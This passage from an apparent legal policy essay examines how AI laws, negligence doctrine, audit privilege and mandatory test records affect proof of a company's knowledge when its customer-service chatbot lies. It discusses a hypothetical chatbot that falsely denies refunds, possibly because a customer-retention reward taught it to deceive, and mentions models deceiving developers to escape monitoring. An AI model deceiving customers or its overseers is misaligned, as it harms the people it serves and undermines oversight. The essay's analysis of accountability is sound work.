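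The California and New York laws focus on disasters. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Its list of critical safety incidents includes a model deceiving its own developer to escape monitoring. Neither provision would cover a model that lies to customers about refunds.

The refund chatbot therefore falls almost entirely outside these duties. It is not a high-risk system in the EU, and the broadband company has not trained a frontier model. If the company fine-tunes a chatbot for the public in California, a separate state law, AB 2013, may require it to publish a summary of the training data, because the law treats fine-tuning as training. A summary that reads "past customer support chats" might satisfy the law without revealing that some of the chats contained false refusals.

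Ordinary negligence law could fill part of this gap. *Catastrophic Liability* cites a 1932 ruling that a tugboat owner was careless for not carrying a working radio, because a radio cost so little compared with the cargo. Most owners at the time didn't carry one either. A version history for a system prompt is also cheap, so a court could find a company careless for not having one, even if no statute required it and its rivals didn't have one. Casper and colleagues propose letting courts compare a developer's documentation with that of its peers. They surveyed six countries and the EU in February 2025 and found that none had such a rule.

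A duty to record test results affects a company's choices only if the company must also run the test. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks but leaves them considerable freedom over which tests to use. A company that fears a particular result can still choose a test that is unlikely to produce it.

### When a required report contradicts a public statement

A report that a company must write can later help prove scienter. In October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. According to Pao and colleagues, Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact and did not mention the dragging. The full facts became public only after California's motor vehicle regulator suspended Cruise's permit.

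Investors sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge in Michigan compared the regulatory record with Cruise's public account and found the gaps between them sufficient for the investors to allege both falsehood and scienter. The judge also let them challenge the claim that the cars had "Level 4" autonomy, a term with a technical definition, but not the looser phrase "fully driverless".

Required reports help a claimant show when the company knew something. Somebody had to collect the facts by a deadline, so the company can't easily say that nobody had put them together. A new Connecticut law goes further by requiring large frontier developers to send their officers and directors quarterly summaries of employees' internal warnings about catastrophic risk. That would make it much harder for executives to deny having received the warnings, though the summaries are anonymous and would not cover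 ordinary lies to customers.

A company can also falsify the report. In 2024 Cruise admitted giving federal regulators a false account of the crash to influence their investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. A claimant in such a case would need underlying evidence, such as the car's video, to show that the company knew the truth.

California penalises materially false statements about catastrophic risk unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. The developer's test logs could prove or disprove this defence.

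These laws could make public statements less informative. Pao and colleagues advise companies to check investor statements for words such as "all" and "every", and to prefer plain language to technical terms that a court could test. This advice is sensible, and checking for absolute words could prevent some false claims. But if the broadband company replaces "our chatbot gets 99% of refund answers right" with "we care about accuracy", its customers learn less and have less to sue over.

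### Protection for companies and outside testers

Under Texas's Responsible AI Governance Act, a defendant is not liable if it discovers the violation through testing, including red-teaming, or in certain other ways, such as through user feedback. This gives companies a reason to test. It also gives them a reason to keep good records, because they would normally have to reveal the test to use this defence.

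The defence probably won't change much. Most of the act's prohibitions require intent, and a company can rarely discover its own intent by testing, although head office might discover what one team was doing. The text also doesn't require the company to fix what it finds, whereas a similar defence in Colorado's 2024 AI act, as first passed, required the company to cure the violation too. The Texas defence applies only to violations of the Texas act, so it would not protect the broadband company from a fraud claim or a suit under the state's general consumer law.

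Other proposals would protect outsiders who look for faults. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts for testing models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes "targeted safe harbors" for researchers and auditors. Auditors would have to follow established best practices to qualify, and someone must still be liable for any harm.

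These safe harbours protect the tester rather than the test result. They could still reduce the damage from a company's silence, because an outside auditor has a copy of the audit findings and can testify about them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to training processes, governance records and staff interviews, which could reveal an undisclosed retention goal. But they accept that the highest levels of assurance, where an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, are not yet feasible.

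### What happened with environmental audits

Starting with Oregon in 1993, more than 20 American states passed laws to protect companies that checked their own compliance with environmental rules. Some laws made the audit report privileged, which kept it out of court. Others granted immunity, which reduced or removed penalties for violations that the company found and reported. Supporters argued, much as AI companies might, that no company would look for violations if the results could be used against it.

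The evidence that privilege increased auditing is weak. In 1998 the National Conference of State Legislatures studied manufacturers and found no measurable increase in audits or disclosures in states with audit laws. Many companies already had good reasons to audit. In a 1995 survey by the accounting firm Price Waterhouse, more than 90% of the companies that audited said they did so partly to find violations before government inspectors did. Both studies relied on companies' own reports, and the states that passed these laws may have differed in other ways.

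The evidence for immunity is better. *Coerced Confessions* (2008), by Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, examined disclosures to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). It found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations if they had immunity for doing so, or if they had recently faced inspections or other enforcement. The study measured reports to a regulator, so it doesn't show that facilities looked for more violations. Immunity could have less effect for chatbots, because hardly anyone inspects them and a company gains little by reporting a violation that nobody was likely to find.

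### Should plaintiffs see the tests?

The best argument for shielding test results is that a company may otherwise avoid looking for deception that would be expensive to fix. If customers' lawyers could never use the results, the company could test without that risk, and at least some customers would benefit from the repairs. Congress has accepted this reasoning for road safety. A federal statute protects accident data from use in court if local authorities compiled it to apply for certain road-safety funds, because they might otherwise avoid studying dangerous junctions. In *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003), the Supreme Court upheld the statute but held that it doesn't protect information that other agencies gathered for their own purposes, such as police accident reports.

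But a company can profit from a false refund denial, whereas a highway authority has little to gain from a dangerous junction. In version D of the refund chatbot, the test log is almost the only evidence that the company knew about the false denials. If the law completely shielded test records, the company could learn that the chatbot denies valid refunds, leave it running, and face only claims that don't depend on what it knew. The environmental evidence gives little reason to expect that a shield would lead to enough extra testing to make up for this.

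Reducing penalties is a better way to encourage testing than keeping the results secret. Under its audit policy, the EPA can waive the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation through systematic checks, reports it within 21 days and corrects it, normally within 60 days. The agency can still recover the money the company saved by breaking the rules, and the policy does not make the audit report privileged. A similar rule for chatbots could spare the broadband company punitive damages if it promptly fixed the refund answers and repaid the customers. The company would still have to hand over the log, which would show whether it qualified for the reduction. Where the only fix is very expensive, this rule would encourage testing less than a full shield would, because the company would still have to pay for the fix.

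### Why records could make motives easier to find

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein, argues that bad motives can be easier to detect when decisions are made by algorithms than when they are made by people. A manager who rejects a job applicant because of her sex can give another reason, and may even believe it. If the company uses an algorithm, someone has to choose the outcome it predicts, the information it may use and the examples it learns from. An investigator can examine those choices, then change one fact about the applicant and see whether the result changes.

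Kleinberg and colleagues say this argument depends on regulation that requires companies to keep the data and a record of their design choices, and to let investigators examine both. They also distinguish the algorithm that ranks applicants from the process that trained it. People may not be able to explain every decision the ranking algorithm makes, but they can still ask why its designers trained it to predict one outcome and not another.

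This applies well to version C of the refund chatbot, whose engineers chose to reward chats after which the customer stayed. An expert could train a copy with a different reward and compare the answers to see whether the original reward led the chatbot to lie. The same test can't be run on a sales manager who lied while working under a bonus scheme.

The argument is weaker for language models than for the hiring software that Kleinberg and colleagues considered. A hiring algorithm usually predicts one outcome that its designers chose, while a chatbot can learn to lie from examples that looked harmless to everyone who approved them. Finding that a reward caused the lie also doesn't show what the engineers knew.

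Without the records, a company's intent is harder to prove when an AI deceives a customer than when a human agent does. A customer's lawyer can put a human support agent under oath and ask who told him to deny refunds. If the broadband company has overwritten the prompt, deleted the training chats and retired the model, the lawyer has no comparable way to find out.
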